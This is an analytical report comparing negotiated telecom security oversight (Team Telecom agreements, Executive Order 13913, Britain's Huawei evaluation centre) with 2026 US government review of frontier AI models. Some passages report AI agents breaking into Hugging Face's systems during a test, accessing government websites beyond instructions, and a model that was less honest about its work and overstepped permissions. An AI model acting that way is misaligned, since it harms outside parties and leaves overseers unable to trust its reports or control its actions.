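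Global Crossing owned a fibre-optic network connecting 27 countries and went bankrupt in 2002 with debts of more than $12 billion. Two Asian companies offered to buy control of it. The Hong Kong company withdrew under pressure from Team Telecom, which feared that the Chinese government would learn whom American officials were wiretapping. The other, Singapore Technologies Telemedia, ultimately owned by the government of Singapore, went ahead with a $250 million investment for 61.5% of the business. In September 2003 it signed a security agreement with the four agencies, and the FCC (2003) then approved the licence transfer with conditions.

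The new owner had to give half the seats on the board to US citizens with security clearances and run the American network from within the United States. The agreement, which the FCC published with its decision, also set out how officials would check compliance. Each year the company had to hire and pay a neutral auditor. The agencies could reject the company's choice, had to approve the scope of the audit, and received the reports. The auditor could inspect sites unannounced, test the network's defences and interview employees in confidence. Officials could visit any part of the domestic network at 30 minutes' notice. If staff learned of a breach, the company had ten days to report it and could not punish anyone for raising it.

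Officials could also respond to a breach by giving the company 30 days to fix it, going to court, asking the FCC to fine the company or revoke a licence, or seeking to bar the company from government contracts. The company conceded in advance that a serious breach would do the country irreparable harm, which is usually one of the harder things to prove when seeking an injunction.

According to Timberg and Nakashima, the agreement became a model for other deals over the next decade. Andrew Lipman, a lawyer who had represented Global Crossing, told them that talks with Team Telecom were "like negotiating with the Motor Vehicle Department". By then the terms were nearly standard, although no agency had written them into a rule. Many of the agreements were public, so a company could look up what earlier applicants had accepted.

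It is much harder to find out whether Global Crossing kept its promises. The company could mark what it sent to the agencies as confidential business information, and officials agreed to protect it. The public could therefore read the promises but not the audits. A clean public record might mean that the company complied, or that officials dealt with its lapses privately.

### Two visits in more than ten years

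The best evidence on monitoring comes from a Senate investigation of three carriers owned by the Chinese state. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Tom Carper, published its report, *Threats to U.S. Networks*, in June 2020. Team Telecom had made security agreements with two of the carriers, China Telecom Americas in 2007 and ComNet in 2009. The third, China Unicom Americas, had received its licence in 2002 without one, so Team Telecom had no promises from it to monitor.

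Officials had visited each of the two companies twice in more than ten years. The Justice and Homeland Security departments had only a handful of people to negotiate new agreements and monitor all the old ones, and applicants waiting for a licence needed their attention more urgently than companies that already had one. No statute had established Team Telecom or given it powers of its own. If a company broke an agreement, the team could complain to the FCC, which did not regularly re-examine licences after granting them. In a later statement from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2021), Carper said the investigation had shown "just how little federal oversight" there had been.

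Team Telecom had also been slow, despite its lack of procedure. China Mobile, another state-owned carrier, applied for a licence in 2011. In 2018 the agencies recommended that the FCC refuse it, and the FCC did so the following year.

China Telecom's case shows that limited monitoring can miss broken promises. Its 2007 agreement was a letter containing five main promises, much lighter than the Global Crossing agreement. In April 2020 the agencies asked the FCC to revoke the company's licences, and the FCC did so in October 2021. It found that China Telecom had wilfully broken two of the five promises. The company had not taken "all practicable measures" to protect American customers' records. It had also not told the agencies about certain applications it had made to the FCC, so the FCC had held evidence of this second breach in its own files. A federal appeals court upheld the revocation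 in December 2022.

The FCC acted partly because of the breaches and partly because it concluded that the Chinese government could exploit and control the company. It would probably have acted on the second ground alone. Still, the case shows that officials can enforce a loosely worded promise. China Telecom's promise of "all practicable measures" is hardly more precise than Anthropic's undertaking to "work diligently" with the government. It had force because the FCC had made compliance a condition of the licence and had to explain in writing how the company had fallen short, in a finding that a court could then review.

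The Senate's report cannot show how often carriers in general break their agreements, because the Senate investigated companies that officials already distrusted. The team monitoring the agreements was too small to visit China Telecom more than twice, so it presumably knew little about the Canadian and European companies on its list.

### Executive Order 13913

On 4 April 2020, while the Senate inquiry was still under way, President Trump issued Executive Order 13913, which made Team Telecom a formal committee chaired by the attorney general, with the secretaries of defence and homeland security as members. The committee has 120 days for a first review of an application, and another 90 days for a second review if standard conditions cannot deal with the risk. It must base any recommendation on a written analysis of the risk, and the director of national intelligence must assess the threat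 in each case.

The order also requires the committee to monitor, after approval, the conditions that the FCC places on a licence, and to develop methods for doing so. If a company breaks a condition and fails to remedy the breach, the committee can recommend that the FCC change or revoke the licence. It can also vote by majority to reopen a licence granted before the order. Companies and officials still negotiate the conditions, but they now do so within a set procedure. The president could not create new penalties by executive order, and the committee depends on the Justice Department for funding.

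HWG (2020), a law firm that represents carriers, advised clients that the deadlines "could prove meaningless in practice". The 120 days begin only when the attorney general decides that the applicant has answered every question, and the order does not limit how long officials may keep asking. Even after that, a contested application can take about 260 days rather than 210, once you add the time for other departments to object, for the attorney general to inform the president, and for the compulsory wait before the FCC hears the result. The FCC had earlier suggested a simpler limit with a single 90-day extension, as it recalled in a notice after the order (FCC, 2020).

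There is little public evidence on speed. GCX, a Bermuda company with an undersea cable business, gave the government a letter of assurances on 25 November 2020, ten months after the January application it concerned (GCX 2020). This is a single case, which began before the order and ran through the first year of the pandemic. In 2021 the FCC adopted standard questions for applicants to answer at the outset, which removes one cause of delay because applicants can prepare their answers. Officials can still postpone the start of the review period by asking for more information.

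Decisions became stricter for Chinese companies. The FCC revoked China Telecom's authority in 2021 and, according to Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*, followed the committee's recommendation on China Unicom in February 2022. It also stopped ComNet and its parent, Pacific Networks. The Department of Justice's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* correctly describes the order's text as neutral between countries and companies, but the decisions reflect officials' view that the danger came from Chinese companies.

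The order was probably only partly responsible. The agencies asked the FCC to revoke China Telecom's licences five days after Trump signed it, so they must have done most of the work beforehand, and the FCC had already turned down China Mobile in 2019. Relations with China had worsened, and senators were asking awkward questions. But the order gave officials a set procedure for reopening an old licence, which matters when worrying facts emerge years after the deal. Revocation ended only the Chinese carriers' services that required a licence. They could keep data centres and internet connections in the United States that did not require one.

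### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain's telecoms companies began installing large amounts of Huawei equipment in the mid-2000s. Officials feared that China might use it for spying or sabotage, but the companies liked the price and the government did not want to forbid it. Under an unusual arrangement reached in 2010, Huawei would pay for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff would take its products apart and read its software. The centre belongs to a company indirectly owned by Huawei, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021).

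A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the centre but set up an oversight board the following year, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's cyber security experts directed the technical work. Each year an outside accountancy firm checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

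At first the reports were reassuring. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance". It attributed the change to problems that the centre itself had uncovered, and considered their discovery a sign that the oversight was working properly.

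One of the problems is relevant to anyone who tests software before its release. The centre's staff read Huawei's source code, but when they compiled it into the binary code that a machine runs, the result did not reliably match the binary in the equipment. They therefore could not be sure that the software they had inspected was the software running in British networks.

The other problems mostly came from poor engineering. One Huawei product contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, which makes it very hard to be sure that a flaw has been fixed in every copy. Li and Soo reported that the 2019 review found further serious technical issues but ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. Huawei promised a large programme of repairs. A year later the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that the company could complete them, according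 to Converge Digest, and it described a flaw in equipment already in use as being of "national significance".

Meanwhile, officials judged the centre itself more capable than before, and the accountants, Ernst & Young, had no major concern about its independence, according to Digital Watch's summary of the 2020 report, *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Huawei's funding evidently did not stop the staff from reporting faults that embarrassed the company. This is a real success for a negotiated arrangement, since no statute required Huawei to open its code and few governments have told the public so much about a single supplier's faults.

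The centre's staff could find careless code, but a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless mistake, and a supplier can send harmful code in an update long after an inspection. Ruling out state interference as the cause of the known defects did not show that China would never exploit them.

In January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could stay in the less sensitive parts of Britain's new 5G mobile networks, up to a 35% limit. In July it reversed that decision, telling operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by 2027. Officially, it did so mainly because of US export restrictions rather than the centre's findings. In May the US Commerce Department had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British experts expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and they did not believe they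 could vouch for the security of the redesigned products.

Politics mattered too. The Trump administration had been urging Britain to exclude Huawei, and nearly 40 of the government's own MPs had rebelled over the issue in March. The repeated findings of bad engineering can't have helped Huawei, since they gave officials less reason to take a further risk on it. But much the same findings had been public in January, when the government decided to let the company stay. A firm can therefore co-operate with its inspectors for a decade and still lose its market because of a decision made in another country, and officials can lose an arrangement that works. Neither side could have prevented this by writing better terms.

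### Who checks, who pays and what a breach costs

The table compares these arrangements with the two from 2026. Formal status was a poor guide to how well monitoring worked. China Telecom's promises were a condition of a federal licence, but hardly anyone checked them. Huawei's arrangement had no such backing at the start, yet a full-time staff examined its products every year.

| Arrangement | Who checks, and who pays | Cost of a breach | What the public sees |
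|---|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing, 2003 | A yearly auditor approved by the agencies, at the company's expense; officials may also visit | Time to repair, then court action, fines, loss of licences or a ban on federal contracts | The agreement, but not the audits |
| China Telecom, 2007 | A few officials, on agency budgets | Loss of licences, if the FCC agrees | The letter, and the breaches 14 years later |
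| Huawei centre, 2010 | Cleared staff at Huawei's expense, under a state-led board | No fixed penalty; loss of official confidence | A report with findings each year |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Commerce and its testers; Anthropic contributes computing power | Commerce may reimpose export controls | Quotations from the letter, and Anthropic's own list |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Auditors and board committees chosen and paid by the companies | None named | The commitments and deadlines |

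Some of Anthropic's promises need much more checking than others. If the company released a powerful new model without giving the government early access, officials would notice the same day. They would find it much harder to notice if Anthropic failed to report a hacker misusing Claude, because the company holds the records, though victims and rival developers might supply some clues. To be confident that Anthropic looks for security risks and fixes them, officials would need something like Global Crossing's auditor, with a right to see internal records and speak to staff alone. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic has published anything that provides for one.

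Testers of AI models also face a problem similar to the British trouble with matching source code to binaries, because a developer can change a model's safeguards from one week to the next without renaming the product. Anthropic's promise to address risks practically requires such changes. Each update will make CAISI's opinion of the classifier it tested in June less relevant, unless Anthropic tells the testers what has changed or lets them test again.

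Anthropic has a strong reason to keep its promises, because it has already lost two products for most of three weeks. But export controls are a crude punishment. If the company reported an attack ten days late, an official who found out would hesitate to take a model away from hospitals and software firms that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic might expect that hesitation and take its smaller promises less seriously. Commerce could impose a milder restriction, such as limiting the model to listed customers, as it did with Mythos 5 in June. Even that would rely on a doubtful reading of export law, which a company with nothing left to gain from negotiating might challenge in court. Global Crossing's agreement, which both sides signed, avoided the problem by setting small penalties for small breaches.

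The Accord has the opposite weakness, since part of it is easy to check but it names no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company must also announce a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls, and that by 31 January it should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. A company that tries to hold the meeting and fails has not broken the Accord. The Accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no audit a year later.

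The companies will choose and pay their auditors, as Global Crossing did. The Huawei centre suggests that payment need not compromise the work, provided the state controls the rest. British officials directed the technical examination, and an outside firm tested the centre's independence every year. American officials could reject Global Crossing's auditor and had to approve the scope of its audits. The published deadlines under the Accord contain no equivalent provisions, so an AI company could, without being dishonest, hire a reputable firm and ask it to examine something of little importance.

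Officials have informal ways to punish a company that ignores the Accord. They can buy from a competitor or examine the company's next model more closely. Consumer protection law might reach a company that falsely told its customers it had passed an audit. A little informal pressure may be enough to make companies keep promises that are cheap and easy to see, such as hiring an auditor. It may not be enough for promises that cost money year after year. Once ministers and reporters have lost interest, a company that cuts its safety team from 60 people to 20 saves a lot of money, and outsiders may see no difference for a long time.

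Publication helps most with that kind of slow decline. People outside government couldn't ask why officials had visited China Telecom only twice, because they didn't know about it. In Britain, operators, MPs and journalists read every year that Huawei had still not fixed its software, and they pressed the company and the government about it. The oversight board described the kind of flaw but left out details that would help attackers. An AI auditor could report on a company's controls in much the same way. Companies would object that competitors might exploit a bad report, and some would probably tell their auditors less if they knew the findings would be published. Huawei had the same worry and more at stake than most, but its centre still produced frank reports.

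The board's reports were frank, but the government never said how little assurance would be too little. The board gave only limited assurance in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and operators went on using the equipment throughout. The Accord leaves the same gap. Neither the government nor the companies have said whether a company's model would stay on sale if an auditor reported in 2027 that the company's controls were inadequate.

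## How bargaining changes what AI companies do

A company makes many of its most important decisions about a new AI model before any official or auditor examines the model. When review is negotiated, the company has to base those decisions on a guess about what officials will do, much as creditors of the big banks did in 2008. The June order made notification voluntary, so the company must first decide whether to tell the government about the model.

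### When it pays to tell the government first

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what this choice depends on. Suppose notifying the government delays a release by d weeks. If the company releases without notice, there is a probability p that officials will make it withdraw the product for L weeks. The company will then also suffer other harm worth R weeks of revenue, such as lost contracts or rougher treatment next time. Releasing without notice therefore has an expected cost of p(L + R), and notifying pays when

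d < p(L + R).

The events of June and July 2026 provide rough figures. About 12 days passed between the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and its reported clearance, and Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If R is zero, notifying is the better choice only when p, the chance of a withdrawal, is above 12/19, or about 0.63. A company that put that chance at 50% would do better to release without notifying.

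Fear of retaliation lowers the break-even probability. For a company that earns $1 billion a week, each $1 billion of lost contracts adds a week to R. If R is four weeks, the break-even probability falls to 12/47, or about 0.26. Anthropic had reason to use a high value for R, since the government had already blacklisted it once. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described Anthropic's settlement with the administration as a "fragile truce". Officials known for holding grudges can thus expect more companies to notify them, even if those officials never withdraw another model.

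The June order's 30-day period of government access is longer than the time Fable 5 was offline. The table gives the break-even probability for a 12-day delay and a 30-day delay, assuming a 19-day withdrawal in both cases.

| Other harm (R) | Break-even p, 12-day delay | Break-even p, 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | Notifying never pays |
| 1 week of revenue | 0.46 | Notifying never pays |
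| 4 weeks | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 10 weeks | 0.13 | 0.34 |

A 30-day review does not have to delay a launch by 30 days, because a company can prepare the launch while officials run their tests. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had been showing the model to the government for a month before the preview, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The 12 days came on top of that month. If OpenAI had known how long officials would take, it could have started earlier or announced a later date. A published timetable would therefore make notifying the government less disruptive, even if officials needed just as long.

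The calculation also assumes that giving notice protects a company from a withdrawal. It did not protect Anthropic, even though government testers had seen Fable 5 before its launch. If notice only makes a withdrawal less likely, the company should multiply L + R by the reduction in probability. Suppose notice cuts the risk from 80% to 30%. If R is zero, notice saves half of 19 days of revenue, or 9.5 days, which is less than the 12 days it costs. Notice would then pay only if R were more than five days of revenue.

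Early notice also did not enable OpenAI to predict the government's terms. Axios reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the number to about 20.

Companies can only guess at p, and a single event can change their guess. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that after 12 June the big question was whether the government had singled out Anthropic. For two weeks other developers could reasonably believe that the risk was high for Anthropic and low for them, but the request to OpenAI made this much harder to believe.

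### What a week of delay costs

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, argued on 26 June that delay does unusual damage in the AI industry. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Ball pointed out that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that its developer earns back much of this in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A developer that loses weeks at the start may never recover the lost revenue. Ball added that investors in $100 billion data centres are counting on customers all over the world, and would not build them to serve 100 companies chosen by the government.

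The review of GPT-5.6 took up roughly a sixth of the time the model could have spent as OpenAI's newest widely available model. Holmberg reported that the general release would come on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That gave GPT-5.6 about nine weeks as the newest model, compared with about 11 if there had been no preview.

The lost revenue was probably well under a sixth, because customers could keep paying for OpenAI's older models in the meantime. The loss also depends on whether competitors are delayed too. If every leading developer has to wait two weeks, each one's profitable period starts two weeks later, but its rivals also catch up two weeks later, so the period isn't much shorter. Ball's argument applies best when officials hold back only one company, as they did with Anthropic in mid-June.

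Ball was also about to work for one of the companies that delay would hurt. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded while Fable 5 was offline, he discussed leaving the Foundation for American Innovation to build a policy team at OpenAI. He said he would remain free to write what he thought. A company's accounts could confirm or refute his claim about margins, but he gave no figures.

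Unlike a delayed launch, a withdrawal harms customers who already depend on the product. When Fable 5 disappeared, businesses that had built on it for three days had to switch back, and in the interview Ball called this the first time AI users had gone backwards in capability. The Cognitive Revolution also reports that foreign partners had told Ball they feared the Americans would turn off their models in a dispute. If such customers start keeping a second supplier, the loss should be counted in R, and it may last for years.

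### Safety work or meetings with officials

The same calculation can help predict where a company will spend its money. Suppose a withdrawal would cost it 47 days of revenue, 19 from the withdrawal itself and 28 from other harm. A new safeguard would cost a week's revenue. If the government has published its standard and the safeguard meets it, the risk of withdrawal might fall from 60% to 10%. That would reduce the company's expected loss by more than 23 days of revenue, so it should buy the safeguard.

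If nobody knows the standard, the same safeguard might reduce the risk only from 60% to 50%. That saves less than five days, and the safeguard costs seven. Spending the week's revenue on briefings and Washington staff might reduce the risk to 30%, which saves 14 days. These percentages are invented, but they show how a company that cares about safety only as a way to avoid a withdrawal could rationally choose the briefings. The briefings could help the company find out what officials want, but they would leave the model no safer, and competitors would learn nothing from them.

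Developers had few clear standards to meet in the summer of 2026. Officials briefed some companies on the new framework in early August, but, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would conduct it, or what the government hoped to learn. The framework referred to a "state of the art" model and a sufficient national risk without defining either.

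In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices matched California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It could do this only because those rules were public. But the document may mostly describe work that the company was already doing.

On the other hand, vague standards may plausibly make companies more careful. A driver who knows that the limit is 70 will drive at 70, but might stay at 60 if he knew only that the police stop dangerous drivers. Similarly, if officials announced that a safeguard must block 95% of attacks, a developer would have little reason to build one that blocks 99%.

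OpenAI's behaviour that summer gives this argument some support. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to cause users "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. In the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the strongest version of GPT-5.6. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new monitoring required an extra 20% of computing power during development. That is a lot of computing power to devote to safety when the government's standard is secret, and it counts against the gloomy prediction above.

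But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason for the spending. Earlier in the summer, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes also stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own networks.

The effect of vagueness on a company's caution probably depends on what the company is unsure about. If it knows that officials are worried about jailbreaks and is unsure only how strong a safeguard they want, a stronger one helps whatever level they require. If it doesn't know what they are worried about, the safeguard may make no difference. In June officials gave several different reasons for acting against Fable 5, and as Ball understood it, their account later shifted to Anthropic's dealings with SK Telecom. Anthropic had been careful about jailbreaks. Its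 head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios at the launch of Fable 5 that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", but the Commerce Department's letter still arrived three days later.

### Notice, staged releases and disclosure

Since June, OpenAI has behaved much as the notification calculation would suggest. In August a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay Astra. In September Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The "of course" suggests that OpenAI no longer seriously considered refusing.

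But fear of a withdrawal cannot explain all of this. Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026) reports that George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's relations with national governments, promised on 5 June to let federal agencies assess its models before release. That was a week before the letter to Anthropic. Osborne may have had the February blacklisting in mind, or the company may have wanted the tests.

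Altman's tone also changed. OpenAI had objected to the June review, but in September Altman called the review of Astra "productive". Officials may have become better at conducting reviews. The review may also have been less of a burden on OpenAI, because the company was already holding the model back while it strengthened the safeguards. Altman also had good reason to be polite, because the government would soon review OpenAI's models again.

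Staged releases changed too. In June, only the approved companies could use GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give most users the model and restrict only its most advanced hacking abilities, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This approach costs OpenAI much less revenue and targets the danger more precisely. Companies were staging releases before the government asked them to, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, but in June the government gained a say in which companies got access.

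A developer that reports a dangerous finding gives officials a reason to delay its product, so it might prefer to keep quiet or not to look. But in August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the top level on the company's own scale. It had come to that conclusion the night before.

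Disclosing early let OpenAI announce the danger and its remedy together, before officials or reporters could suggest a different remedy. OpenAI may also have doubted that it could keep the danger secret. After Amazon reported the jailbreak in Fable 5, no developer could assume that a flaw in a product on sale would stay hidden. Outsiders are much less likely to discover what a model did during training or in a private test. OpenAI has disclosed some incidents of that kind, including the break-in at Hugging Face. But nobody can tell from the disclosures how common concealment is, because they don't include the findings that companies successfully hide.

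### Internal use, foreign launches and open weights

A review that begins when a company plans to release a model adds a burden to releasing it but not to using it privately. The company can still use the model to write code and help design the next one. In the interview about joining OpenAI, Ball predicted that companies would increasingly make their most consequential decisions before any public release, when rules triggered by release do not apply.

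Ball's argument about the cost of delay is a reason for developers to release a model rather than keep it internal, since an unreleased model brings in no sales. A company may accept that loss for a while if the model speeds up its research enough. No developer is known to have kept a model internal to avoid government review, but one that did would have little reason to announce it.

The Hugging Face incident shows why internal use matters. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, as testers commonly do, and the harm fell on an outside company. A review just before release would have come too late. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back its largest run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter security.

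OpenAI's own rules already covered unreleased models. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers the confinement of models during research and the testing and monitoring of models that staff use internally. These rules cover more than a review tied to release, but OpenAI enforces them itself. Its executives can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

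Developers might also try to avoid review by releasing a model abroad first or publishing its weights, though no American developer is known to have done either for this reason in 2026. A foreign launch would be a poor way to escape a government that relies on export controls. The more likely effect is that foreign customers choose other suppliers. RANE warned in June that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

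If a company published its model's weights, officials could not recall them, so L would be close to zero. The company would still have to fear R, and officials who knew of the plan would have a strong reason to act before publication. But the main deterrent is commercial, because a developer that has spent a fortune on training and has a few months to earn it back will rarely want to give the model away.

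### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

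Some circumstances suggest political pressure. The announcement came the day before the signing of the Accord. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. A company in that position would not want to launch a model known to ignore limits.

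Still, the evidence for OpenAI's own explanation is stronger. No report mentions a government request, whereas in June OpenAI had said it was limiting GPT-5.6 because officials asked. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were dishonesty and overstepping, not the hacking ability covered by the June order's threshold. OpenAI's researchers also didn't need the government to tell them that the new model was a step backwards, because they could compare it with the first Astra. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called that model its most aligned to date and reported that, in tests designed to tempt a model into attacking nearby systems, GPT-5.6 tried in 56% of cases and the first Astra in none.

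OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving the model. The first Astra was still on sale, the company expected its next models to be more capable, and it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers, which would have put pressure on OpenAI whatever the government did.

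The August delay of Astra looks similar. OpenAI said it had to slow development under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, long before the government began this kind of model review. It then held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, probably longer than the 12 days GPT-5.6 spent in preview. A complete account of OpenAI's delays in 2026 would have to attribute much of the lost time to the company's own decisions.

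Companies can't be relied on to hold themselves back without any government pressure, because they can rewrite their own rules. In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. In the new version of its policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world could end up less safe.

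On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain large training runs. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later called for industry-wide limits because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would show that it had met that limit.

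## Who gains when terms are negotiated

The industry-wide limits OpenAI has called for could protect the public from dangerous training runs, and would also protect OpenAI from any competitor that would otherwise have kept training. Regulation often helps some company as well as the public, so even if a developer gained from the 2026 reviews, that doesn't show that anything went wrong.

Critics have made three complaints about those reviews: capture by the industry, extraction by officials, and favouritism, in which officials treat some companies better than others for reasons unrelated to risk. Companies have more bargaining power than officials under capture and less under extraction, so evidence for one often counts against the other.

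### What a charge of capture has to show

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A few companies each have a lot at stake and lobby hard, while each member of the public loses too little to lobby against them. Stigler thought that an industry with enough political power would try to use the state to keep out new competitors, and a review of AI models would keep them out if only established developers could afford it.

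This theory makes it easy to suspect capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, and the historian David Moss complained that scholars often inferred capture from little more than a rule that the industry liked. They wanted anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry had intended the change and acted to bring it about.

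Before the June order, the government's review window was cut from 90 days to 30. The cut meets part of this test, since companies had lobbied for a shorter window. But nobody has shown that the public needed 90 days or that the lobbying caused the cut.

Favouritism and extraction need different evidence. For favouritism, it helps to know who took part in the negotiations, who saw the text, and whose costs rose. For extraction, the main question is what the company gave and whether that was related to the danger.

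### The meeting of 4 August

In June the White House said it would create the voluntary framework "in collaboration with AI developers". Just Security points out that the order named no other partner outside government. Officials had already briefed some companies. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a much smaller developer of open-weight models, among those at a briefing on 19 May.

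On 4 August officials showed the framework to a larger group. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, counted more than ten American companies. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". But a month later Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Both reports could be right if officials invited a few small companies and left out the rest.

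The large companies may not have had much control over the text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* said officials would show them the completed version. The companies had negotiated over benchmarks and timelines in July, so they must have known roughly what was coming. But an industry that had captured the process would probably have read the document before it was finished. OpenAI and Anthropic had also "chafed" at reviews they considered inconsistent, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

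The charge of favouritism is stronger, because officials decided to share the framework's details only with companies taking part, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against theft by insiders. A small developer whose whole value lies in one model would want to read those terms before handing the model over. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the review. They would then miss whatever goodwill came from volunteering.

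On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture", and entrench the largest laboratories' models.

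The evidence supports little more than the possibility of capture. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, which is a fair description of the effect, since the companies in the negotiations could plan around rules that others couldn't read. Neither the letter nor the reporting shows that those companies asked for the secrecy, and the White House declined to explain it. The government released 132 pages in the suit over the framework's records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that officials were still keeping the text secret in October, when Democrats in Congress pressed them about it.

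### Whose costs rose

From what is known of the framework, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carry most of the direct burden and many of their rivals carry none, which fits badly with the idea that the leading laboratories designed it to hold back competitors. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. During the 30 days, the framework would limit employees' access to a model, keep the model in a high-security environment, and require detailed logs of who used it. Companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the exemption for open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up.

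The industry is also divided about what it wants. Gao describes OpenAI as seeking a single federal standard that would replace state laws. Anthropic wants compulsory tests and would let the government block a dangerous model, but it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. Google favors an industry-backed, federally supervised body that would check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned together against early limits on open-weight models, arguing that such limits would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

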